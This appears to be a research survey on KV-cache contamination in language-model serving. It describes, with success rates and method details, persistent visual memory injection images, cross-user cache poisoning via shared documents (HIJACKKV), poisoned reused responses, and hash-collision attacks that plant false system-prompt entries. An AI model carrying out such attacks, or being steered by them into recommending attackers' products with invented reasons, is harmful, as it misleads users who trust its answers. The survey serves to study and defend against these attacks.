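Instructions to forget can also look more effective than they are. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, told agents to forget a piece of information and then gave them ordinary tasks. In one of three test suites, the information never came up again. But when the researchers asked the agents six questions, one of which was what they had been told to forget, the agents revealed the information in response to at least one question in every test episode in all three suites.

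### Three ways to restore the cache

Restoring the session's cache to its committed state removed every flip. Zhang and Yang tested three methods:

- Rebuilding the cache from the committed transcript gave 0 flips in 63 cells.
- Truncating the cache, which means cutting off all entries after the committed point, gave 0 in 36.
- Restoring a copy of the cache saved at the committed point also gave 0 in 36.

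The researchers tested the last two methods only on the four susceptible models, so their results have a smaller denominator. All three methods change only the affected session, so other users of the server keep their caches.

Truncation works because attention is causal, so the branch can't have affected the entries before it. To go back, an application only needs the number of tokens it had committed, so Yao and colleagues' checkpoints store positions and references instead of copies of the cache. They take up at most 4.4 KB, while a full copy of the cache for 10,000 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take 1.3 GB.

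The argument requires that the software leave old entries unchanged when it adds new ones, which it does not always do. Some systems store the cache at reduced precision but keep the most recent tokens at full precision in a buffer. When the buffer fills, the software compresses its contents and may compress the older entries a second time. If a rejected branch fills the buffer, removing the branch from the cache does not undo the changes to the older entries.

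Huang and Wu (2026), in *Testing Quantized KV-Cache Maintenance*, added a four-token branch to the caches of two small models under three compression settings, then truncated the cache to remove it. The branch was long enough to trigger compression. After truncation, the retained part differed from its earlier state by 0.5% to 10.8%, and the most likely next token changed in one of the six model-setting combinations. Restoring a complete checkpoint recovered the earlier state exactly, as did truncating an uncompressed cache. Truncation was also exact in all 18 tests on llama.cpp, including 12 with compressed caches, because that engine did not rewrite older entries.

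Huang and Wu did not test with an attacker or examine whether the altered entries reveal anything about the branch. The changes are probably more like the rounding errors discussed earlier than a surviving instruction. But an application that needs an exact rollback from such a cache should restore a checkpoint or rebuild the cache. The same applies to models with a recurrent state, which Zhang and Yang's audit did not cover.

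Serving software could also handle rollback. *Execution-State Capsules* (2026) describes a system in which rollback restores the whole session to an earlier committed state. It notes that a KV cache or prefix cache does not offer this by itself.

### The cost of going back

Rebuilding is the most expensive of the three methods, and the only one whose cost Zhang and Yang estimated. They timed prefill on a serving engine for inputs of up to 960 tokens and fitted a straight line,

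$$t(n)=16.17+0.0127\,n\ \text{milliseconds},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. For 960 tokens this gives 28 milliseconds. All the costs below are extrapolations from that line. They compare rebuilding one session with flushing the whole server's cache, which forces every session to start again.

| Situation | Rebuild one session | Flush the server |
|---|---|---|
| 64 users sharing a server | 101 ms | 6,481 ms |
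| 32 agent sessions | 2,301 ms | 73,620 ms |
| One session of 128,000 tokens | 1,620 ms | 1,620 ms |

The flush figures add up the delays for all users, so the advantage of the local repair is about 64-fold in the first row and 32-fold in the second, which is the number of sessions a flush would disrupt. This conclusion does not depend on the exact timings.

The extrapolated times are probably too low for long contexts. Zhang and Yang call the line a conservative lower bound, because the work of attention grows faster than the number of tokens. As a rough check, full recomputation with Llama-3.1-8B took 6.6 seconds per example at 32K tokens in the KVEraser experiments, while the formula gives about 0.4 seconds. The hardware and software may differ, and the 6.6 seconds includes writing the answer, but a gap this large is a good reason not to plan a system around the extrapolated values.

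Truncation avoids most of this computation because it discards entries without computing new ones. A simple rollback with an ordinary cache therefore involves little of the trade-off between speed and a clean state that makes deletion from the middle difficult.

It returns when the application discovers the problem late. Suppose an agent reads a hostile page at step 18 of 20 and a detector raises the alarm after step 20. Going back to step 17 is exact, but the application loses the last three steps. To keep the useful work in them, it has to run them again without the page. Yao and colleagues show that an exact method must repeat

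$$T-\tau+1$$

steps in the worst case, where $T$ is the current step and $\tau$ is the step at which the unwanted text arrived. Here, that is three steps instead of all 20. If the page had arrived at step 2, the application would have to repeat 19.

In tests, this kind of replay recomputed an average of 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart, and leaked nothing. The reduction is somewhat optimistic because the software had exact information about which later turns were unrelated to the unwanted text. The method also assumes that the agent would have received the same later inputs without the page. This is reasonable for a recorded tool result but not for a person's replies, since the person may have been responding to something the agent wrote because of the page.

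Text copies of the branch may also survive elsewhere. Zhang, Jing and colleagues found this in version 2.13.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit. After a rewind, the agent's view of the conversation was correct, but the function that saves conversations to long-term memory read the unfiltered log. It saved rejected turns in six of nine test histories.

### How far the result extends

The fault occurs only when an application continues from a retained handle. Common serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang use exact prefix caching instead, so a request that no longer contains the branch does not reuse the branch's entries, even if they are still in memory. An agent that sends its full message list to such a server at every step is therefore not exposed to it. Zhang and Yang say so, but they could not determine how commercial providers manage their caches.

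Matching tokens do not guarantee valid cache entries if the server has a fault. Zhang, Jing and colleagues interrupted the loading of stored entries in vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that keeps cache entries outside the GPU. Under one recovery setting, the server kept listing 128 positions as available although nothing had been written to them. A second customer's request matched the listed tokens, and in all ten runs the model wrote a tool call that named the wrong customer. The researchers did not execute the calls, and the first customer's private value did not appear in any of the 71 outputs they checked. Missing data caused this corruption, so the experiment does not show that a rejected branch can survive in a prefix cache.

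How stronger models would behave is less clear. The largest model in the audit has 36 billion parameters, and the method needs direct access to the cache, which providers of closed models do not offer. But since keeping the old cache is equivalent to keeping the rejected text in the context, ordinary prompt-injection tests should be a good guide. After a faulty rollback, a model should obey an instruction in the rejected branch about as often as it obeys the same instruction on a web page.

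The branch can also affect models that resist it. In a supplementary test, Zhang and Yang left the attacker's text in the context and measured the probabilities of the two choices. Even in the models that always chose correctly, the probabilities shifted towards the attacker's option. The two conditions in that test differed in their text, so it can't isolate the effect of the cache, but it suggests that some of the zeros in the table reflect a safety margin that might be too small on another task.

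The scripted task probably makes the attack easier in one respect. The decision immediately follows the rejected branch, and the final message asks for the kind of information that the branch supplied. In a long session, the agent might process thousands of tokens between the rollback and the next sensitive action. Those tokens could dilute the branch's influence, but the model would also compute their cache entries with access to the branch, so they could carry some of that influence forward.

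## Does an attack outlast its removal by default, or only when trained to?

In the most direct test so far, an attack outlasted its removal only when researchers trained it to. The attack used an altered image to plant a recommendation in a later reply, and it stopped working completely once the model could no longer attend to the image. When the researchers optimised the image so that its effect would survive removal, the attack succeeded in about 40% to 90% of conversations, depending on the recommendation. The evidence for plain text is less clear, because some deleted facts and instructions keep influencing a model even though nobody optimised them to do so.

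### An image that waits for a question

*Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2026) describes the original attack. An attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by at most about 3% of its range and posts the photograph online. A user downloads it and shows it to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The model describes the picture correctly and answers unrelated questions normally. When the user eventually asks about a topic the attacker chose, such as which stock to buy, the model gives the attacker's answer.

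To keep the image dormant, Schlarmann and Hein optimised it to produce a normal first reply and the attacker's later one, and they varied the length of the conversation in between. Without these two measures, the attack failed almost completely after the first turn. They counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's answer appeared in reply to the trigger question and not before.

The tests covered three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four targets: a stock, a political party, a car and a phone. The attack could still succeed after more than 25 turns and over 10,000 tokens of unrelated conversation. Rewording the trigger question lowered the success rate only slightly. Images optimised against Qwen3-VL-8B worked about as well on two fine-tuned versions of that model. The recommended car did not exist, and the models' replies often included made-up reasons to buy the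 attacker's product.

The image stayed in the context throughout these tests, so this is ordinary prompt injection and not contamination.

### Training an image to survive removal

Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache*, masked the image when the trigger question arrived but kept all the cache entries computed for later tokens. The original attack's success rate fell to 0%, and the model declined to recommend a stock, as it normally does with an unaltered photograph.

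They then changed what they optimised the image for. Let $x$ be the image, $C(x)$ the later entries that the model computes while the image is visible, and $L$ a measure of how far the model's answer is from the attacker's. A small change to the image affects $L$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct route}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial L}{\partial C}\,\frac{dC}{dx}}_{\text{indirect route}}$$

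While the image stays visible, the optimisation can use either route. Suppose an attack improves the result by 10 through the direct route and by 0.1 through the indirect one. It works well, but masking the image removes 99% of its effect. Dobre and colleagues instead measured $L$ with the image already masked. The first term is then zero, so the optimisation can improve the result only by changing what the image leaves in later entries. In both cases, the optimisation changes only the input, not the model's weights.

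The team first tried this with soft prompts on Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. A soft prompt is a passage whose token vectors the attacker adjusts directly instead of changing its words. The team optimised 18 soft prompts, covering three harmless passages, two targets and three random starting points. After several unrelated turns, the masked passages still produced the attacker's answer.

This shows that persistence is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens. All 18 runs used the same sequence of test questions, which the team had also looked at during development. The attack was also not always subtle. After six unrelated turns, 12 of the 18 prompts had left all the other replies as good as the unattacked model's, but four had caused at least one reply that the grading model scored zero. An attacker also can't put a soft prompt on a web page, because its vectors don't correspond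 to real words. Zhang and colleagues found that real text can serve a related purpose, using optimised prefixes in shared caches.

### Four ways to remove the image

Images don't have this delivery problem. Dobre and colleagues tested their optimised version, which they call persistent visual memory injection, on Qwen3-VL-8B in four removal settings. They optimised separate images for each setting. In two settings, the application also compacts the conversation by replacing it with a summary, and it keeps the summary's cache entries.

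| Setting | When the model loses the image | What it can attend to at the trigger question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late masking | When the trigger question arrives | All text | About 80–90% for stock and party, 40–60% for car and phone |
| Early masking | After its first reply | All text | About the same |
| Late masking with compaction | After it writes the summary | System prompt, summary and later turns | 89% (stock and party only) |
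| Early masking with compaction | After its first reply | System prompt, summary and later turns | 70% (stock and party only) |

The early-masking result is more surprising because the model has access to the image only while it answers one question about the photograph. Whatever trace the image leaves in that exchange is enough to change a recommendation several turns later.

The gap between the targets could come from the targets themselves or from the images, because the stock and party attacks used photographs of landmarks, while the car and phone attacks used a different image collection.

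Some of the attacks also damaged the model's unrelated replies, so Dobre and colleagues tested a variant optimised to keep those replies close to normal. Under late masking, the variant raised the average quality of unrelated replies in the phone attack from 0.46 to 0.92 out of 1 and hardly changed the success rates. Under early masking, success fell from 62% to 32% for the car and from 50% to 18% for the phone, and the unrelated replies did not consistently improve. Hiding the attack is apparently harder when the image has only one turn to take effect.

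### Longer conversations and a second model

The attack works almost every time in short conversations and weakens as they get longer. For the phone, success fell to about 20% at the longest lengths in the main test. The success rate may understate the attack's remaining effect, because the model sometimes named a different party from the one the attacker chose, which counts as a failure.

Part of this decline came from the training, because the first images were optimised on conversations with at most six unrelated turns. Dobre and colleagues also optimised images on up to 12 turns and tested both kinds in conversations of 100 turns, or up to 40,676 tokens. The stock attack succeeded on 85% of the images optimised on up to 12 turns and 50% of those optimised on up to six. Optimising on up to 20 turns brought no further gain.

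These figures use the best of three attempts per image. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can test several candidates and publish the one that works, but the averages over all attempts were much lower, at 42% and 23%.

The attack also worked on Gemma-4-12B. With late masking, it succeeded in over 90% of conversations with up to three unrelated turns and in 73% of those with six. The unaltered image never produced the attacker's answer. In 40 of Gemma's 48 layers, tokens attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens, so the trigger question could not have attended to the image in those layers even without masking. The influence must have passed through the cache entries in between, either in the eight layers with full attention or in steps from one window to the next.

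The two models' rates are not directly comparable because the researchers trained the Gemma images differently and for longer. They also tested each image in only two conversations, both of which they had used during development.

### Compaction that keeps cache entries

Compaction is a harder test because the model loses the earlier conversation as well as the image. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Penaloza, Malenfant et al., 2026) reports that keeping cache entries through compaction, instead of recomputing them, made training on text games 1.2 to 11.3 times faster. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to build systems that keep these entries.

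In Dobre and colleagues' test, the model wrote its own summary, and a conversation counted as a failure if the attacker's target appeared in the summary or in any earlier reply. When the model could see the image until it finished the summary, the attack succeeded in 96% of conversations immediately after compaction and in 78% after four more turns. When early masking prevented the summary's tokens from attending to the image, the rates were still 76% and 56%.

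The model wrote less coherently in some of these conversations. About 81% of all summaries were fully coherent with late masking and 93% with early masking. In one case the summary repeated "the photograph of the" until it reached the length limit, and the model then still recommended the attacker's stock. If we also require a coherent summary, a coherent recommendation and no reply graded zero, the success rates fall to 64% and 57%. A careful user might notice some of the remaining attacks, but most would look normal.

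In the compaction test, Dobre and colleagues did not run the same summaries through a fresh prefill, so they can't tell how much of the effect comes from the summary's text and how much from its cache entries. They excluded summaries that name the target, which rules out the most obvious textual explanation. But a summary might still lead to the recommendation indirectly, for instance by describing the user as someone who wants a quick answer about investments.

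### Swapping the caches

For the two masking settings without compaction, the researchers held the text fixed by taking a conversation in which the attack had succeeded and running the same tokens through the model again with the unaltered photograph. This gave them two caches that differed only because of the changed pixels. They split each cache into entries from the first turn and entries from the later, unrelated turns, and tested every combination. In every test, they masked the image at the trigger question.

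| First turn's entries | Later turns' entries | Image optimised for late masking | Image optimised for early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image | Altered image | 100% | 100% |
| Altered image | Original image | 7% | 76% |
| Original image | Altered image | 20% | 0% |
| Original image | Original image | 0% | 0% |

The first row is 100% because the test included only successful attacks. In the last row, the text was still the conversation that the model had produced under attack, but with clean cache entries it never led to the attacker's answer. The cache therefore accounts for the whole effect in these conversations.

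Where the influence was stored depended on how the image was trained. Images optimised for early masking stored most of it in the first turn, while those optimised for late masking needed both groups of entries. Recomputing only one group would therefore have stopped most of the late-masking attacks, but not all.

The replies written under attack don't contain the target, but for late masking they evidently make the attack more likely to succeed. Dobre and colleagues repeated the test with conversations that the model had written while seeing the original photograph. Cache entries computed with the altered image then produced the attacker's answer in 57% of cases for late masking and 92% for early masking.

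The team also looked for the attack in the model's internal states. They compared the model's state just before it answered the trigger question in the attacked run with its state at the same point in the same conversation with the original photograph. They averaged this difference over images to get a single direction, then measured how far each new attacked image moved the state along it. This distance separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95 at every length beyond 2,800 tokens. They tested only the stock target.

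This direction may have little to do with memory. The model computes its first output token from the same state, and it normally refuses to recommend a stock, so the direction could mainly separate answering from refusing. It would then predict the attack's success whatever had caused the model to answer. Steering the model along the direction, or removing that direction, would help settle this, but the researchers have done neither. A defender also could not use the measurement as it stands, because it requires the original photograph.

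### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs white-box access, meaning the model's weights and the ability to compute gradients through it, and must choose the trigger topic and target answer in advance. The attacker controls only the image and doesn't need to know the rest of the conversation. The attack also requires the application to remove the image but keep the later entries.

All the successful attacks were on open models with 8 or 12 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the strongest current systems. Dobre and colleagues did not test whether a persistent image works on a model the attacker can't access. The original attack's success on fine-tuned models suggests that it might work on closely related models, but the persistent version has to control the later entries more precisely and may transfer less well.

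### Ordinary text also leaves traces

Ordinary text sometimes leaves something usable behind after it is removed, which is puzzling if the original attack does not. After Li and colleagues deleted the skill file, the model still often chose the attacker's tool, even though the file was plain text that nobody had optimised to survive deletion. In the rollback failures that Zhang and Yang found, the rejected text's own entries were still in the cache, so those failures are not a second example.

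Other evidence comes from models that discard parts of their context as they work. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) asked models about information that had already left a sliding window of recent tokens, and treated successful recall as evidence that the information remained usable. Recall does not show where the model holds the information.

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng et al., 2026) examined the cache directly, training models to reason in blocks, summarise each block and then mask it. With Qwen3-8B, it compared keeping each summary's cache entries with recomputing them from the remaining text. The model wrote the summaries in the same way in both cases. Recomputation lowered accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems from 66.1% to 50.8%. The kept entries evidently helped, but the model had been trained with such entries, so part of the drop may have occurred because the recomputed ones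 were unfamiliar.

They also inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block. A probe trained on the next summary's entries correctly predicted 60% to 70% of the digits, although the summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode. The summary after that could not attend to the block with the passcode, but the probe still predicted 26.7% of the digits from its entries for the 8B model and 23.0% for a 32B model, compared with 10% by chance. The probe performed exactly at chance on entries from before the passcode.

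So even irrelevant content leaves a weak trace. If the digits were independent, a probe with 26.7% accuracy per digit would get the whole passcode right about once in 740 attempts. An attack that has to produce a particular company's name could easily fail with a trace this weak, so the original attack's 0% success rate doesn't rule out some trace of the image in the cache.

### Training the model instead of the input

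Penaloza and colleagues trained the model to use such traces, without altering the input. They told Qwen3-4B that it had been assigned one of five fruits, had it write numbers in ascending order, and then removed the assignment from the cache, so the only remaining clue was in the cache entries for the numbers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the model named the right fruit up to 100% of the time. Recall was unreliable only when the model had written just 16 or 32 tokens of numbers.

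In a harder version, which is closer to a hidden instruction, the assigned object was sometimes a television, but the final question still offered only fruits. Before training, the model gave "television" almost no probability. After training, and with enough number tokens, it answered "television" every time it should have. The model trained on fruits could also recall actors' names, which it had not been trained on, so it had learned something more general than a code for five words.

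Whether an attack outlasts its removal by default therefore depends on the model as well as the attack. Training an agent to work from retained cache entries may also teach it to use what a deleted hostile passage left in them. This is an inference, since Penaloza and colleagues tested only harmless assignments, but it would be unwise to assume that today's failure rates will hold for such agents.

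### Did the later tokens have a reason to remember?

One hypothesis that could reconcile these results is that later tokens store a conclusion only if it was useful when the model processed them, and a dormant instruction produces no such conclusion. None of the experiments above tests this directly.

This explanation fits several of the results. In Li's prompts, the rule, the changeable field and the request were all present during prefill, so the model could work out the answer in advance. In Cai and Cai's register experiment, the deleted value was relevant to the kept message, so looking it up could help the model process that message. But a stock tip doesn't help a model explain how to improve one's balance. Counting upwards doesn't require the name of a fruit either, until training rewards the model for carrying the name along.

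Research on planning in language models offers some theoretical support for the view that attacks don't outlast their removal by default. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, where the model computes something useless for the current token but useful for later ones, from breadcrumbs, where what helps the current token also happens to help later ones. It found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2 and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds evidence from Gemma 2 that breadcrumbs contribute more than pre-caching to a model's ability to predict tokens further ahead. If breadcrumbs dominate, a dormant instruction should leave little usable information behind. However, a larger model might store more of it, since pre-caching appears to increase with size.

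*The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) put two plain-text instructions in a system prompt, a directive to follow and a defence against revealing the prompt. As compression removed more of the prompt's entries, the models kept following the directive but increasingly ignored the defence, which matters only if a user asks for the prompt. The hypothesis predicts this for a dormant instruction, but the defence also came first in the prompt, so its position could explain the difference.

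The passcode result counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, because the model had no reason to remember those digits. At most, having a reason to compute something determines whether the trace is strong enough to use. The original image attack may also have failed for unrelated reasons. Its optimisation rewarded a normal first reply, which could have reduced the image's effect on nearby cache entries, and the model normally refuses to answer the trigger questions. A weak trace might be enough to decide between two suppliers but not to overcome a refusal.

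A test could use plain text and an unmodified model. A passage instructs the agent to recommend supplier A if anyone asks, and a second version names supplier B. Two further texts of equal length surround the passage. One compares the suppliers without choosing between them, and the other is about gardening. The experimenter writes both in advance, so the agent can't copy the recommendation into its own words. After prefill, the experimenter deletes the passage's entries, keeps everything else and asks for a recommendation. The influence of the deleted instruction is

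$$D=P(A\mid\text{passage named }A)-P(A\mid\text{passage named }B).$$

The remaining tokens are identical in both versions, so $D$ should be zero if nothing usable survives. With 400 independent runs of each version, the standard error of $D$ is at most 3.5 percentage points.

The important variable is whether the comparison of suppliers comes before or after the passage. If it comes after, computing which supplier to prefer is useful for processing its tokens. If it comes before, causal attention prevents the passage from affecting it, and only the gardening text can carry the instruction forward. The hypothesis predicts a clearly positive $D$ when the comparison comes after the passage and a value near zero when it comes before. If $D$ were just as large with only gardening text after the passage, the hypothesis would be wrong, and dormant instructions would persist by default. If $D$ were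 zero in both orders, the experiment would need a derived fact like Cai and Cai's to check that the method can detect persistence.

Running the same test on larger models, and on a model before and after training with retained entries, would show whether model size or that training gives dormant instructions more influence.

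## Can contaminated entries reach other users' requests?

Contaminated entries can reach other users if a server shares its cache between them and matches stored text by wording without checking what came before it. In laboratory tests of this design, an attacker who knew the model but had only ordinary access to the server could make it give another user a wrong answer that the attacker had chosen. The attack worked about 90% of the time, even though the other user's request contained no hostile text. Servers that reuse only exact prefixes resist this attack, but weak cache keys, software bugs and memory faults can still give a request the wrong entries.

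### Why operators want looser matching

Exact prefix caching is safe because identical preceding tokens give identical entries, but it misses many chances to save work. If a company's assistant puts the current time at the top of every prompt, followed by a 10,000-token handbook, the prompts stop matching after a few tokens and the server has to process the handbook again for each question.

Position-independent reuse avoids this by storing the handbook's entries under the handbook's own text. *KV-Repurpose* compared the two methods on 2,500 requests for long documents. A few documents came up often, but only 20% of requests shared a fixed opening. With 30 GB of storage, exact prefix caching found 3.3% of the tokens in its cache, while position-independent reuse found 63.9%. Even with 1 TB, exact prefix caching found only 17.9%.

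Reused entries may lack context they should have or carry context they should not. *KV-Repurpose* shows the effect of missing context, because it encodes each document without any user's text in front. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, this did not affect performance on questions about a single research paper, but the score on one set of questions that require several documents fell from 0.80 to 0.50.

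An attacker exploits the unwanted context. Zhang and colleagues added random noise to cached entries and found that a deviation of about 20% was enough to change a model's output. As described earlier, putting different text in front of a passage shifted its keys and values by more than 20%.

### Selective recomputation

To recover lost accuracy, many of these systems recompute some of the reused tokens, usually 10% to 20%, in their new context. CacheBlend recomputes the tokens whose entries differ most from what the new context would produce, and EPIC recomputes the first few tokens of each chunk.

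If a system recomputes 10% of a 1,000-token chunk, 100 tokens get new entries and 900 keep their old ones. The new entries are not fully clean either, because their tokens still attend to old entries in the same chunk. Mao and colleagues found the same problem with edited records.

Selective recomputation was designed to restore accuracy, but a chunk can support accurate answers to most questions and still carry an attacker's answer to one of them.

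### Planting an answer in a shared document

In *HIJACKKV*, the attacker is an ordinary user who cannot read or change the cache, the model or anyone else's prompt. The attacker puts a crafted passage in front of a text that other people are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ. The server then stores manipulated entries for that text and may supply them to another user.

The other user's request contains neither the crafted passage nor its entries, so the passage can influence the answer only indirectly, through the entries of the harmless text that followed it. Zhang and colleagues searched for passages that would produce the chosen answer under this condition, much as Dobre and colleagues optimised images to work after masking. In the main experiments, the attacker ran this search on a local copy of the target model.

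The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-8B on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and SQuAD, which cover general knowledge, and MedQA and PubMedQA, which cover medicine. Another language model supplied a specific wrong answer for each open-ended question. A targeted attack counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's answer and would not have given it without the attack. Manipulated entries made up 30% of the victim's context.

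Without recomputation, the targeted attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases across the twelve combinations of model and question set. With 10% of the reused tokens recomputed, it succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases, with an average of 88%.

The paper's headline success rate is 94%, which matches the average share of answers that changed at all. The attack produced the attacker's specific answer 90% of the time, averaged over all the settings. The 90% figure is more informative because reusing entries from another context changes many answers even without an attack.

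Recomputing more tokens helped, but slowly. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer on HotpotQA.

| Share of reused tokens recomputed | Random choice | EPIC | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| 20% | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% | 65% | 71% | 73% |
| 40% | 43% | 63% | 55% |
| 50% | 31% | 49% | 38% |

At 30% recomputation, both EPIC and CacheBlend restored the model's accuracy without an attack to 72%, compared with 73% for full recomputation, but the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. An operator who checked only this accuracy would wrongly conclude that the reused entries were safe.

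When at least 20% of tokens were recomputed, choosing them at random stopped more attacks than either purpose-built method. Perhaps the tokens that matter most for accuracy are not the ones that carry the attacker's answer, although the experiments do not test this.

### Distance, other models and plain text

When manipulated entries made up only 10% of the victim's context, the attack still succeeded in 53% to 81% of cases, depending on the recomputation method. The paper's term "hit rate" refers to this share of the context, not to the share of requests that find a match in the cache.

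To imitate a longer conversation, Zhang and colleagues inserted unrelated text before the question. The attack succeeded, on average, 55% of the time after 1,024 tokens of this text and 47% after 2,048. The attacker does not need to predict the exact wording of the question, because reworded questions still produced the chosen answer 94% of the time. In a programming test with shared skill files, manipulated entries corrupted the model's code in 95.5% of cases.

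Attacks were much less reliable on models the attacker had no local copy of. Passages optimised on Llama-3.1-8B produced the attacker's chosen answer in about 37% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B and 35% on Qwen3-8B, but only 11% on Qwen3-4B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models represent text too differently from the model used in the search. But Llama-3.2-3B, which is about as accurate on these questions as Qwen3-4B, gave the attacker's answer 44% of the time, so weakness cannot fully explain the low rate on Qwen3-4B.

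When Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimised passage with ordinary text, a short instruction to give the wrong answer worked in 17.5% of cases, and a longer passage of false information worked in 23.5%. This suggests that influence can outlast its source without optimisation. Random tokens never worked, so the wrong answers were not a side effect of damaged entries.

Ordinary text can therefore leave usable information in the cache entries that follow it, at least for a minority of questions. The shared text was relevant to the question here, which fits the hypothesis that later tokens retain earlier information that helps to interpret them. A passage of false information followed by unrelated text would be a better test.

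### Defences tested against the attack

Removing entries from the cache did little to stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues tried RobustKV, which drops entries that receive little attention, and CachePrune, which drops entries linked to particular neurons. After these methods had removed half of the cache, the attack still succeeded about 79% of the time. With general cache compression methods, it succeeded an average of 97% of the time. Compression keeps the entries that most influence the output, including the manipulated ones.

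Only heavy recomputation brought attack success rates down to a low level. Recomputing 80% of the reused tokens cut the rate to between 11.5% and 13%, but took about 3.5 times as much computation as recomputing 20%. An attacker can also prepare for recomputation by simulating it during the search, which raised success by up to 19% in the tests.

### What the attack assumes

The attack works only if the server combines position-independent reuse with a cache shared between users, and the attacker knows this. If each user has a separate cache, the manipulated entries can affect only the attacker's own requests.

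The attacker must also contaminate a document's entries before the server stores clean ones, because a server that already holds clean entries does not need to store new ones. Contaminated entries for the most popular documents would reach the most victims, but those documents are also the most likely to be cached already. Zhang and colleagues consider moderately popular material, such as shared code or internal documents, the most practical target.

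The main experiments assume that the attacker has inserted the entries and that the victim's request reuses them. The 90% figure is the success rate when both happen. How often they do depends on the traffic and on how the server clears old entries, and nobody has measured this with realistic workloads.

The attack does not apply to systems that encode each document on its own before sharing it, as *KV-Repurpose* does.

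The two papers disagree about how common the vulnerable design is. Zhang and colleagues write that the LMCache add-on already offers position-independent reuse commercially. *KV-Repurpose*, which appeared three months later, describes LMCache as built mainly for exact prefixes.

### Reusing a response without its reasoning

A shared cache can also hold the model's own earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues studied a system that keeps a response's cache entries but not those of the reasoning before it. For each later query, the system retrieves the three most similar responses and puts their entries before the query. The attacker uses only the chat interface to steer the model into misleading reasoning, then lets the system save the response.

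Zhu and colleagues tested three open models on GPQA, which contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The attacker wanted a particular wrong option on GPQA, and code that ran but misbehaved in a specific way, such as sorting in the wrong direction, on the programming tasks. In the table, "same" means the later query was the one the attacker had prepared for, and "retrieved" means the system found the stored responses while answering a different query.

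| Model | GPQA, same | GPQA, retrieved | MBPP, same | MBPP, retrieved | BigCodeBench, same | BigCodeBench, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 24% | 57% | 44% | 61% | 28% |
| GLM-4-9B | 79% | 22% | 71% | 46% | 77% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 20% | 40% | 37% | 67% | 22% |

These rates, 40% to 79% on the same query and 16% to 46% through retrieval, do not by themselves measure contamination. The stored response explicitly contains the attacker's answer, which a model might repeat even from a clean cache.

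For the same-query test, Zhu and colleagues encoded each stored response twice, once after the misleading reasoning and once alone. The response tokens were identical both times, so only the discarded reasoning could explain a difference in results. The attack succeeded more often with the cache entries computed after the reasoning, for all three models on all three sets of tasks, and the gap was widest in programming.

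The discarded reasoning seems to have little effect unless the remaining text reinforces it. In a simpler version of the attack, which used misleading reasoning but did not ensure that the response would contain the attacker's answer, the success rate fell to between 0% and 12% on the programming tasks.

The GPQA results are harder to interpret because the model sometimes picks the attacker's option even with no stored response. Random guessing among four options would select it 25% of the time, and the retrieval results on GPQA are all slightly below that, so they provide no evidence that the attack carried over to new science questions. The programming results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to introduce one particular bug by chance.

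The retrieval test favoured the attacker because, according to the published set-up, the researchers built the store from attacked examples. The test therefore did not show whether poisoned responses would be retrieved ahead of ordinary ones. The researchers also compared the two encodings only on the same-query test, so it is unclear how much the discarded reasoning contributed to retrieval success.

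A supplementary experiment by Zhu and colleagues better isolates the cache's effect. They wrote pairs of discarded passages that differed only in the value they named, followed by a retained passage that named neither value. They then applied the difference between the two resulting sets of cache entries to Qwen2.5-7B and measured which value the model preferred. In 83 of 96 pairs, the preference shifted towards the value in the corresponding discarded passage. The average shift in log-odds was 0.68, which roughly doubles the odds.

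This agrees with Cai and Cai's finding that kept entries can convey a deleted value. But a shift in preference does not necessarily change the model's output, and the effect was small for some tasks, including arithmetic.

Since a standard prompt-injection detector flagged only 1% of the stored responses, checking only the retained text is insufficient.

Zhu and colleagues also tested *HIJACKKV* on their own tasks with a limited computing budget. The attack succeeded in 2% to 68% of cases, with an average of 29%, so the near-perfect rates in the original paper evidently depend on the task and the effort put into each passage.

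### Two texts under one key

Exact prefix caching is safe only if the server correctly recognises when two texts are the same. Many servers check this by comparing short numbers, called cache keys, rather than the tokens themselves. They divide the text into blocks and compute each block's key by applying a hash function to the block and the previous block's key. If two different texts produce the same key (a collision), the server can supply one text's cached entries to a request that contains the other.

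Wu, Ying and colleagues found in *Cache Me, Catch You* that several serving frameworks used hash functions built for speed, for which an attacker can construct collisions. They tested this on vLLM 0.6.4 with a copy of a real chatbot's system prompt, the fixed instructions that open every conversation. Finding a colliding block took about 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost roughly \$0.05. The server then used the attacker's entries every time, and the model followed a false instruction about a software package.

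This contamination is more direct than in *HIJACKKV* because the victim's request attends to the entries of the attacker's own tokens, so the attacker does not need to hide any influence in harmless text.

The attacker needs ordinary access to the service, a cache shared with the victims and knowledge of the system prompt. The genuine prompt's entries must also be missing from the cache when the attack begins. Frequent requests normally keep those entries cached, but Wu and colleagues point out that the system prompts of several chat platforms, including Grok and Qwen, contain the date, so they change daily. Shortly before midnight, an attacker can plant entries for the next day's prompt. If this succeeds, the server uses the planted entries for all users for the next 24 hours.

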